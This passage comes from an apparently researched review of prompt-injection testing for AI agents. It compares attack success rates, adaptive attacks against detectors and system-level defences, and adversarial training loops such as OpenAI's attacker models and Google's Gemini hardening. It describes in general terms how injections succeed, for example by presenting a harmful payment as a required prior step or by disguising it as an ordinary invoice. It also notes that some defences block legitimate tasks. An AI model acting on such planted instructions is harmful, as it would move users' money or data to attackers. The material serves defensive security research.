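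The models also had different weaknesses that the overall rates didn't show. Opus 4.6 revealed a previous user's password in 9 of 15 contests, and the other two models did so once each. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a conference paper because of forged review scores in 8 of 15 contests, and the others never did. Larger follow-up tests confirmed both patterns. A company choosing between these models would learn more from results on a few scenarios like its own than from the overall ranking.

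The models in this test only produced text and had no working tools, so the rates don't carry over directly to agents.

### What a run of failures rules out

If testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. With a true rate of *p*, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

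The calculation assumes independent attempts, which security tests rarely provide. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that the 720 failed attempts on Claude Code were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If all ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent attempts than 720, and the upper limit rises from 0.4% to about 4%. Likewise, attacks succeeded in none of the 129 browser scenarios, a result that impressed The Decoder, but up to about 2% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

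Small tests rule out very little. Jain and colleagues calculate that the true success rate could be as high as 43% even after five contests with no successes.

These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code used a different approach, so no number of failed attempts at the old attacks could have ruled it out.

### What repeated attempts did to Claude Opus 4.5

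The November 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5, mentioned earlier, are old, but they allow a closer look at what repeated attempts achieve. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, takes them from a chart in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. The last two columns below are calculations, not measurements:

| Attempts | Measured success | If every attempt had a 4.7% chance | If 63% of scenarios had a 7.5% chance per attempt and the rest had none |
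|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The last column fits much better than the assumption of equal chances. Other mixtures might fit too, but the risk was clearly concentrated in some scenarios. If the simple version is roughly right, another hundred attempts of the same kind would have achieved almost nothing, and attackers would have needed a new idea for the remaining 37%.

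Sources disagree about which test produced these figures. VentureBeat and Narisetty and colleagues say they come from coding tasks, while The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a benchmark by Gray Swan. The system card supports The Decoder, because Anthropic reports results there for one, ten and a hundred attempts only on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. The coding test used one and 200 attempts, and its attack success rates were far lower, at 0.3% and 10.0% with extended thinking.

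The mistake matters because the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks rather than an adaptive attacker. The attacks, which people had written in a competition, worked on several models. The rise from 4.7% to 63.0% therefore came from trying more attacks, not from learning.

The figures may also include more than indirect injection. Anthropic published one chart for indirect attacks and another that added direct injections and jailbreaks, which raised the success rates. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi quotes the 4.7% right after saying that direct attacks often worked, which suggests the figure came from the combined chart. If so, the rates for indirect injection alone were lower.

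The number of attempts also affects comparisons between models. In the same chart, a single attempt was 2.7 times as likely to succeed against Gemini 3 Pro as against Opus 4.5. After a hundred attempts, the ratio fell to 1.5. Anyone can send the invoice assistant a hundred emails, so the company should give more weight to the results for many attempts.

### Checking the score by hand

An attacker that optimises a score is likely to find flaws in it. When Nasr and colleagues trained a model to attack StruQ, it learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo the phrase and earned a high score without showing anything about the defence. They checked by hand that none of their successful attacks had merely exploited the scoring.

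Ordinary code is harder to fool than a model, but it can still miscount successful attacks. Jain and colleagues recorded 108 successful attacks in their 945 contests. When they searched the defenders' whole output for forbidden text, including refusals, the total rose to 152. Many of the additions were harmless, such as a refusal that repeated something the attacker had written. But the narrower check also had faults. In one scenario, its filter for refusals could hide real leaks because it reacted to a word in the protected email address. In another, the check counted an attack as successful if an account number appeared in a list of tasks, even if the task was to investigate a suspicious transfer.

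Test results should count crashes separately from successful attacks. The competition originally recorded 4,277 wins for attackers, but in 838 of them the defending software had crashed. Removing those contests cut the gap between the best and worst defences from 44.7 to 26.5 percentage points.

The opposite error is to count a defence as secure when it has only blocked the task. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, Protect AI's detector sometimes flagged the attacker's target secret as an attack and removed it. This prevented the theft, but also any legitimate task that needed the same information. Nasr and colleagues excluded those cases.

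Measuring clean utility reveals this kind of failure if testers use the same version of the defence as in the attacks, and similar tasks. In the competition, a typical defence gave a helpful answer to 99.1% of ordinary questions within three attempts, and the safer defences were no less helpful. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the questions came from different scenarios than the attacks, some may have gone to other versions of the defences, and a model judged the answers.

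Reading the successful attacks also shows how many of them are different. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large set of successes may be mostly one attack repeated. For example, a thousand invoices all disguised as a correction from the finance department reveal one weakness. Testers should group successes by the weakness they exploit and report the number of groups as well as the total.

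### Fixing and testing again

Rerunning an old attack once is a weak test of a fix, because the attack may fail by chance. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks three times each against the model they had originally succeeded against, and a third of the replays failed even though nothing had been fixed. At that rate, three failures in a row would happen by chance about 4% of the time, and more often for a less reliable attack. Only 12% of replays succeeded against the other two models, so attacks collected against an old model are a poor test of its replacement.

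Old attacks are still useful for catching a weakness that returns. But a fix may block only the wording of the old attacks, so testers also need new ones aimed at the repaired version. Jain and colleagues tested a simple fix this way. They added a paragraph to the prompt telling the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the main text, and the attacker wrote new attacks for each contest. Over six scenarios, attack success fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. Forged review scores, which had worked in 13 of 45 contests, stopped working. Attacks in the password scenario still worked in 18 of 45 contests, as before, because the paragraph did not address that weakness.

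The fix should address the weakness as directly as possible. If text in an invoice has caused the assistant to pay a new account, checking the account number will help more than training the detector to recognize one attacker's wording. The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt or a tool, and record how many attempts the attackers made and which methods they used.

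## Which defences held up when attackers adapted

Many defences that stop fixed attacks fail once an attacker revises the text to get past them. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, nearly every defensive prompt, trained model and detector that researchers attacked seriously failed in this way. System-level defences did much better, but they have faced weaker attackers, and some stop the agent from doing much of its ordinary work.

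An attack can be optimised without being adaptive, that is, without being tailored to the defence it faces. In one set of tests in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), researchers refined their injections against an undefended Gemini 2.0, then reused the same texts with a defence switched on.

### Prompts and trained models

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, ran one of the earliest adaptive tests of defences for agents. They used 100 cases from InjecAgent and two small agents, built on Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. Their eight defences were:

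- three detectors: a trained classifier, a general-purpose model that answered yes or no, and a filter for improbable strings of text
- four changes to the input: a warning, delimiters, a repeated request, and paraphrasing of the outside text
- fine-tuning on attacks that the model had resisted.

The attacker had the weights of both the agent and the defence, and used them to calculate which tokens to add to the injection. Against a detector, it looked for tokens that would make the agent act on the injection and the detector let it through. Every defence failed in more than half the cases. On the Vicuna agent, fine-tuning had reduced attack success from 56% to 12% before the attacker adapted. The trained classifier flagged 61% of the original attacks on that agent but only 1% of the adapted ones.

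These results prove that the defences can fail, but not that they had no effect. With no defence, the original attack on the Llama agent succeeded in only 9% of cases, so the optimised text was a much stronger attack. The study's main comparison doesn't include the optimised attack on an undefended agent, so it can't show how much each defence weakened that attack. The optimisation also used the target's weights, which few real attackers have.

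Nasr and colleagues released a larger study in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Of the twelve defences they tested, ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks. They attacked eight of the ten with an automated search and with human competitors, using 80 AgentDojo cases from the Slack, travel and workspace suites.

The search succeeded in 99% of cases against spotlighting and 95% against repeating the user's request, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. Human competitors beat spotlighting 265 times and the repeated request 178 times. One successful injection presented the attacker's action as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the harmful action looks like part of the task.

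Neither prompt protected Gemini well even before attackers adapted. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 30% of cases with no defence, 28% with spotlighting and 21% with the repeated request. Nasr and colleagues mention success rates as low as 1% for static attacks on these defences, but that figure matches the result for spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections.

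Meta SecAlign did no better against the search. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with the standard attack and 96% with their search. They also used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, which succeeded against StruQ in every case. The model usually imitated system instructions, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a text's style can override its role tags.

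Another group's attacks on the original SecAlign had less consistent results, succeeding 46% of the time on one benchmark and 88% on another, according to Narisetty and colleagues.

### Detectors

A detector makes an attack harder because the text has to pass the check and still make the agent follow it. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the detector's confidence score and verdict after each attempt. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded in 94% of cases against Prompt Guard 2, 90% against both Protect AI's classifier and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard.

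An outsider wouldn't normally see those scores. But anyone can download Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard or Protect AI's classifier, so an attacker who guesses which one a company uses can get the same scores by testing texts on a private copy.

Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, and a detector strict enough to stop them would also stop a lot of genuine correspondence. PIGuard already blocks too much. The agent completed 39.2% of ordinary tasks with it switched on, compared with 74.2% without it.

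Detectors that rely on a hidden test failed too. The attacker beat DataSentinel by redefining the terms of the user's task instead of replacing it. For example, a request to judge the mood of a text produced a verdict on whether the text was spam. DataSentinel's model still returned its secret key, so the attack passed the test. The application then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

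A search that had no description of MELON still defeated it, because some texts happened to trigger the harmful call in the main run but not in MELON's second run. An attacker who knew the design could write that condition into the text, which explains the rise in attack success from 76% to 95% mentioned earlier.

Success rates can also hide how many different attacks still work. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites tests with ASPIRE, a system that counts each combination of method, setting and harm as a separate vulnerability. PIGuard reduced the attack success rate more than MELON or spotlighting did, but it removed only 12.5% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 18.8% for MELON and 7.3% for spotlighting. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

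### A cheaper attacker

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so they gave their attackers generous resources. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to measure what an attacker with far fewer resources could do. AutoDojo's attacker plants one injection in content that the agent would read when handling any of several user requests. The attacker doesn't know the requests or which defence is running, and learns only how many times the attack succeeded.

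In each round, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviews the best texts so far, suggests why others failed, and writes a new one. After six rounds, AutoDojo reports the best text. The main tests covered ten defences and five models, using 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel suites. Ma and colleagues left out the workspace suite because agents in it often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's.

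AutoDojo sometimes scores lower than the standard attack, mostly against weak defences. It starts from existing attacks but must report a new text, even if an old one worked better. A real attacker would use whichever text worked best, so the higher of the two scores is the better guide.

The table combines the main results. "Detailed feedback" marks the tests by Nasr and colleagues, in which the attacker saw the agent's output and could make up to 800 queries per case. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the Meta SecAlign row. "Success counts" marks AutoDojo's tests on GPT-4o-mini. Attack success is the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded.

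| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Attacker's access | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | Detailed feedback | 74.2% |
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | Success counts | 66.7% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | Detailed feedback | 74.2% → 75.3% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | Success counts | 66.7% → 59.6% |
| Repeated request | 21% | 95% | Detailed feedback | 74.2% → 73.2% |
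| Reminder before each tool result | 39.3% | 40.4% | Success counts | 66.7% → 68.4% |
| Fine-tuning of Vicuna-7B | 12% | Over 50% | Model weights | Not measured |
| Meta SecAlign | 5% | 96% | Detailed feedback | 56.7% (original Llama) → 73.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | Detailed feedback | 74.2% → 72.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 54.2% | 49.4% | Success counts | 66.7% → 63.2% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | Detailed feedback | 74.2% → 39.2% |
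| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | Success counts | 66.7% → 47.4% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | Detailed feedback | 74.2% → 58.8% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | Detailed feedback | 74.2% → 39.2% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 28.0% | Success counts | 66.7% → 43.9% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | Success counts | 66.7% → 64.9% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | Detailed feedback | 74.2% → 57.7% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | Success counts | 66.7% → 63.2% |
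| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | Success counts | 66.7% → 49.1% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | Success counts | 66.7% → 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | Success counts | 66.7% → 26.3% |

Every defence with a strong result in the table also reduced the agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. PIGuard, Protect AI's classifier and CaMeL stopped most or all static attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but each lowered the agent's task completion rate by between 19 and 40 percentage points. ROPE and Progent offered the best balance between security and task completion in AutoDojo's tests, lowering the completion rate by 7 points or less.

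### Why PIGuard scores 71% in one study and 28% in another

Nasr and colleagues wrote a separate injection for each case and revised it using the agent's output and PIGuard's score. AutoDojo had to find a single injection that worked across several requests, using only a count of successes as feedback. The two attacks were also tested on different agents. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo beat PIGuard in 4.6% of cases.

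The number of attempts explains part of the gap. When He and colleagues attacked PIGuard with up to 200 attempts per case, they succeeded in 52.5% of cases on Gemini 2.5, between the other two results. But half of the successful searches by Nasr and colleagues needed 46 queries or fewer, and increasing AutoDojo's rounds from six to twelve raised its success rate only from 28.0% to 30.8%.

More information doesn't necessarily help a small attack either. When Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo the scores from PIGuard and the reason for each failure, its success rate fell to 23.4%. The attacking model concentrated on getting past PIGuard and wrote texts too mild to influence the agent. Separate feedback on each request was more useful in the travel suite, where the success rate rose from 8.6% to 15.7%. This suggests that tailoring the text to a particular request accounts for some of the difference,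 but no study has varied these factors one at a time across the two set-ups.

Meta SecAlign's results vary even more. Attacks by He and colleagues succeeded in only 24.6% of cases, with up to 200 attempts per case, while successful searches by Nasr and colleagues typically needed 37 queries against the same model. The quality of the attacker must have mattered more than the number of attempts.

Which figure is relevant to a company depends on what an attacker can see. An attacker who emails invoices to the invoice assistant learns only whether money arrives, as in AutoDojo. If the assistant is a commercial product, the attacker can buy a copy and watch how it responds, which is much closer to the conditions behind the 71%.

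### Requests that leave the decision to a document

AutoDojo's results also depended on how much the user's request left open. Ma and colleagues sorted the requests into three groups:

- The user gives the action and all its details, such as a change to a specific new address.
- The user gives the action but leaves some details to a document, as in "pay the bill in this file".
- The user leaves the action itself to a document, as in "do everything on my to-do list".

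The table shows AutoDojo's success rate for each group with GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | User gives everything | Details left open | Action left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| Protect AI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

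Detectors look for text that resembles an instruction, but an attacker doesn't need to write an instruction when the user has already told the agent to act on a document. In one test, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and PIGuard removed nearly all of the standard injection from the bill. When AutoDojo generated what looked like an ordinary bill, with the attacker's account as the new place to pay, PIGuard passed it unchanged and the agent paid. An employee who types "pay the attached invoice" exposes the invoice assistant to the same attack.

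The pattern is plausible, but the last column covers only 24 cases, built from four user tasks. AgentDyn has 114 such cases, and two of its three suites showed the same pattern. In the third, the daily-life suite, attacks on undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded in more than 66% of cases in every group, perhaps because the agent read much the same material whatever the user had asked for.

Progent and DRIFT avoid the problem partly by refusing to act. When a request doesn't name an action, they often permit only tools that read. This blocks the attacker, but it can also stop the application from carrying out the tasks on a user's to-do list. A more specific request helps with any of these defences. If the user writes "Pay Harlow Paper £1,840 at the account on file" instead of "deal with the new invoices", the contents of an invoice have much less influence over what the application does.

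### How much depends on the model

Claude Haiku 4.5, like GPT-5 Mini, resists AgentDojo's standard attack so well that almost any defence looks excellent when tested on it. Even with no defence, the standard attack succeeded against Haiku in only 0.3% of AutoDojo's cases, and the adaptive attack in 1.8%.

Stronger attackers reveal larger differences between defences. On GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting reduced the success rate of Nasr and colleagues' search attack from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard reduced it to 49%, while Prompt Guard 2 made no difference. Spotlighting, which was useless on Gemini 2.5 Pro, therefore seemed to slow the attacker on a model that was harder to fool. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget would have closed the gap.

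*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared two attacks on undefended models across 80 AgentDojo cases. One was a gradient attack, and the other was a search in which GPT-5 wrote and revised the injections. On the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B, the search succeeded 45.2% of the time and the gradient attack 24.1%, although only the gradient attack had access to the model's weights. In a follow-up test on two suites, replacing tokens at random worked about as well as following the gradient.

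Against GPT-5, the search succeeded in only about 5% of attempts. But when Hofer and colleagues ran the whole search four times, at least one attempt succeeded in 30% of cases. The success rate also depended heavily on the attacking model. For texts meant to work across many tasks, it fell from 4.7% to 0.4% when GPT-5 mini wrote the injections instead of GPT-5. A company that tests its defences with a cheap attacking model could easily miss most of the attacks a better one would find.

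Gradient attacks developed on Qwen3-4B almost never worked on GPT-5, so withstanding gradient attacks transferred from another model is a very easy test of a defence on a frontier model.

Newer attackers have outperformed AutoDojo in some tests. AutoPI, built by Damianakis and Psounis, tries all 132 types of injection in a published catalogue, then revises the ones that fail. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, its success rate was 20% to 50% higher than those of AutoDojo and two other recent attackers. It also had more information, since it had access to the user's request and the agent's visible replies and tool calls.

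Damianakis and Psounis also cite a Google result in which an adaptive attacker did better when restricted to one technique. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by the unrestricted attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker could only fake a turn in the conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker had missed successful attacks because it hadn't explored that technique thoroughly.

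### Are system-level defences sturdier?

AutoDojo's results support the claim. Across the three AgentDojo suites combined, its success rate was at most 9.0% against CaMeL, ROPE, Progent and DRIFT with each of the five models. On AgentDyn, its highest overall success rate against any system-level defence was 12.7%, for Progent.

This result also makes sense because CaMeL and ROPE check where a value came from, and better wording can't turn an attacker's account number into a trusted one. DRIFT relies partly on models that judge tool calls and look for suspicious instructions, and an attacker can try to word instructions to get past those models. AutoDojo more than doubled the standard attack's success rate against DRIFT on every model, while the success rate against CaMeL hardly changed. This suggests that the protection comes from the parts made of ordinary code.

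*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from nine defended set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each answer before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

Secrets are relatively easy to protect because a filter can search for known text. For the invoice assistant, the nearest equivalent is a check that an account number is on the supplier list. It is harder to write code that detects a misleading summary.

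Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent independently, on a small open-weight agent, Qwen2.5-7B. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites and ran the whole test three times:

| Suite | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, attack written for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

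The third attack presented the harmful action as a routine step with prior approval, so that the model that writes Progent's policies would permit it. Progent held up, but the attack was weak. It was a single text, written by hand with knowledge of the defence but not revised after it failed. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instruction.

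The agent was also less useful with Progent. Under the standard attack, it completed 27.1% of the users' tasks with Progent and 45.2% without it. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle, but they openly acknowledge these limits. They propose a gradient attack as a harder test. Results from Hofer and colleagues suggest that a well-resourced search would be harder still.

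The rest of the evidence also has gaps. Nasr and colleagues, who ran the most demanding tests, did not test CaMeL or similar designs. No attack succeeded against CaMeL in 389 cases on GPT-4o-mini, but many of those cases share the same injection text, so they represent far fewer independent attempts. CaMeL also completed only 26.3% of its ordinary tasks on that model, which gave attackers fewer opportunities. On GPT-5.4-mini, where CaMeL completed 52.6% of tasks, 1.8% of attacks succeeded, all of them in the travel suite.

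AutoDojo probably underestimates the risk to Progent and DRIFT. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the injections with a cheaper model inside those defences, then measured success with GPT-4o. They also found that at least one of four earlier attackers was stronger than AutoDojo against DRIFT. ROPE's scores also warrant caution, because four of its five authors worked on AutoDojo.

In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants read the code of DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT, worked out their hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks tailored to them. The reported rise of up to 50–60% is the largest across the three defences, so DRIFT may have done better. But the experiment shows that an attacker can study a system-level defence with little effort when its code is public.

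The most important missing test is of attacks that cause harm without breaking the rules. Benchmark attackers usually attempt an action unrelated to the user's request, which these systems are best at blocking. An attacker who wants the invoice assistant to slightly overpay a genuine supplier does not need a forbidden tool or an untrusted account number. Narisetty and colleagues name such attacks as the next thing to study.

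### Defences that hold by blocking the work

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentDojo makes strict defences look more practical than they are. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something, and its documents rarely contain legitimate instructions, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first. Every AgentDyn task requires a change of plan and includes legitimate instructions. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's.

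With GPT-4o and no attack, the agent completed 53.3% of these tasks without a defence, 30.0% with DRIFT, 10.0% with PIGuard, 6.7% with Progent, and none with CaMeL or Protect AI's classifier. CaMeL also let through no attacks, but that means little because the agent completed no tasks. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking for confirmation, so the figures may be too pessimistic for a workplace where someone can approve an unexpected step.

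Li and colleagues conclude that training may be the more practical approach, because Meta SecAlign completed 55.0% of tasks and let through 9.0% of attacks. However, they used only AgentDojo's standard attack. Nasr and colleagues achieved a 96% attack success rate against the same model, which makes that conclusion hard to accept for an application that can spend money.

Ma and colleagues later ran AutoDojo on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, which completed 46.7% of the tasks with no defence. They left out CaMeL because it would have needed new policies for each suite:

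| Defence | Tasks completed | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| DataFilter | 41.7% | 21.4% | 36.6% |
| PIGuard | 25.0% | 6.6% | 14.8% |
| Protect AI | 1.7% | 8.2% | 19.1% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 15.2% | 12.7% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 43.3% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

ROPE performed much better than the other defences and preserved most of the agent's usefulness, though an independent test of that result would be valuable. Progent did much worse here than on AgentDojo. In the daily-life suite, its policies obstructed users more than attackers. The agent completed only 5% of ordinary tasks, while 28.5% of adaptive attacks and 31.0% of static ones succeeded. Li and colleagues found that Progent has trouble assigning the right permissions when an agent has many tools.

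## Training defences on the attacks that automated testing finds

Developers can also train a model on the attacks that succeed against it in testing. StruQ and SecAlign trained models once, on injections that researchers produced from fixed recipes. Adversarial training repeats the process. An attacker searches for whatever works on the current model, the model learns to resist it, and the attacker starts again on the new version.

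### A contest between an attacker and a model

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) expressed the contest between attacker and defender as a single optimisation problem. The work was on image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with pixel changes too small for a person to notice.

```
choose θ to minimise:  average over x of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ) ]
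```

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is an input, δ is the attacker's change to it, and L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker solves the part in brackets by finding the change that makes the current model's answer most wrong. Training then adjusts θ so that even this change has little effect. For an agent, x would be the user's request and the content the agent reads, δ would be the injected text, and L would be high if the agent did what the attacker wanted.

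Adversarial training aims to minimise a model's loss on the worst possible attack. Training on a fixed collection of attacks minimises the average loss over that collection instead, so a model can resist every attack in the collection and still fail against one outside it.

Training on new attacks for every version of the model doesn't help much if the method for finding them is weak. Mądry and colleagues compared an attack that changes all the pixels in one step with an attack that takes many small steps and recalculates the best direction each time. When the attacker could make fairly large changes, networks trained on the one-step attack had no resistance to the many-step attack. A network trained on the many-step attack still recognised 89.3% of handwritten digits under the strongest attack in the tests. On small colour photographs, a harder task, the figure was only 45.8%.

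*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains why training on one-step attacks fails. A model can reduce its training loss by making the attacker's calculation inaccurate, without becoming harder to fool. Adding attacks developed on other models to the training data improved resistance to attacks from models not used in training.

Text is harder to defend than images because an injection can be any passage that fits in an email or web page. No known method finds the most effective passage, so researchers usually use a language model to search for effective ones. A defence trained on the results may be weak against attacks the search misses.

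### OpenAI's loop for its Atlas browser agent

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train attackers before Atlas. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied the method to indirect prompt injection, where attacks are hard to score because attackers can have many different goals and no single grader covers them all.

In December 2025 OpenAI described the loop it uses to harden Atlas:

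1. An attacking model writes a candidate injection, such as an email for the user's inbox.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on the injection and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, several times, before submitting a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker according to whether its attacks succeed.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against its best attackers, giving priority to attacks that currently work.
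6. OpenAI also uses the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's context, and system-level safeguards.

This attacker can see the agent's reasoning, which gives it an advantage over outsiders, who can't. Some of its attacks led the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. Others used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. By the time of the post, all Atlas users had a model trained on the new attacks.

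OpenAI's post shows that the loop finds real weaknesses. However, OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before and after this training, so the post does not show how much safer Atlas became. OpenAI also did not publish the training's effect on ordinary tasks.

### What OpenAI reported later

In July 2026, OpenAI published figures for GPT-Red, a later attacking model, and for GPT-5.6, which it trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The figures don't cover Atlas separately.

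GPT-Red trained alongside a group of defending models. In each exercise, it could change one tool result or a few unprivileged files. OpenAI used code and judge models to reject attacks that broke these limits, so that they earned no reward. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. The whole run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model.

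OpenAI then tested GPT-5.6 in several ways, some much closer to its training than others:

| Test | Relation to the training | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Same attacker | 0.05% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | A type of attack that an early GPT-Red discovered | 4.1%, down from 94.8% on GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's strongest indirect attacks, and types of task left out of training | Same attacker, unseen attacks or tasks | Between 11% and just under 50%, depending on the set |
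| Scenarios copied from a 2025 public competition | Same attacker, new scenarios | Under 4% |
| Human entries from that competition | Other attackers, but fixed texts written before GPT-5.6 existed | None |

For the third row, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. This is a fair test of whether resistance extends to harder attacks, but both halves came from the same attacker, so it doesn't test resistance to other attackers. Scoring errors also made a perfect result impossible on some tests.

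None of these tests used an independent attacker that adapted to GPT-5.6. The attacks in the Gray Swan benchmark came from outside OpenAI, but they were also fixed in advance. In Anthropic's July comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better on that benchmark than GPT-5.5. The benchmark is small, but the result suggests that much of the improvement against GPT-Red didn't carry over to attacks from other sources.

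GPT-Red is nevertheless a useful tester. OpenAI reports that it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI cautions that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

### Google's results with old and new attacks

Google published more detail about its training data for Gemini 2.5. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, the researchers built it in three steps:

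1. They generated varied conversations in which the model used tools and had access to invented private data.
2. They ran three automated attackers, then had a model turn the successful injections into thousands more.
3. They used a warning in the prompt to get safe answers to the same conversations, and kept only answers that completed the user's request without obeying the injection.

Google fine-tuned the model on these answers and also used reinforcement learning, then ran the three attacks against the new model. TAP grows a tree of rewritten injections and prunes the weak ones. Actor-critic has one model write injections and another suggest improvements. Beam search adds random tokens and keeps those that help the attack.

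The table shows the share of test conversations in which each attacker's best injection made the model send out a user's passport number, first for an undefended Gemini 2.0 and then for Gemini 2.5:

| Attacker | Email tool, used in training | Calendar tool, left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

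Training stopped nearly all attacks based on random tokens, but was much less effective against attacks in ordinary language. Google reports an average reduction of "47%", meaning 47 percentage points.

Google also tested the new model on 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0. The injections' success rate fell from 92% to 18%, but the researchers acknowledge that this test alone would have led them to overestimate the new model's robustness.

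In the calendar test, a warning not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text, helped far more than training. It reduced TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But the warning would hinder users who want to share such information, and the researchers expect it to work less well in more complicated attacks. They conclude that adversarial training is necessary but not sufficient, partly because they trained and tested with the same attack methods.

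### Attackers that repeat themselves

Rewarding an attacking model only for success does little to steer it away from a trick that already works, so it can produce thousands of training examples that all teach the same lesson. In OpenAI's earlier experience, automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

GPT-Red's developers saw this when they trained an attacker against a single defender. Training against several defenders with different weaknesses encouraged the attacker to study each one. In an experiment with nine fixed models, attacks found on one model often failed on the others.

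He, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the group behind AttriGuard) found in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that training on repetitive attacks can make a model more vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. They added attacks from a trained attacker to a model's training data, and most of these followed just two templates. Attack success rates fell for attacks like those in the data, but rose from 25.7% to 30.7% for a family the model had not seen.

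Their own method, RETA, rewards the attacker for variety as well as success:

1. The attacker writes an injection, and the software tests it on an undefended model.
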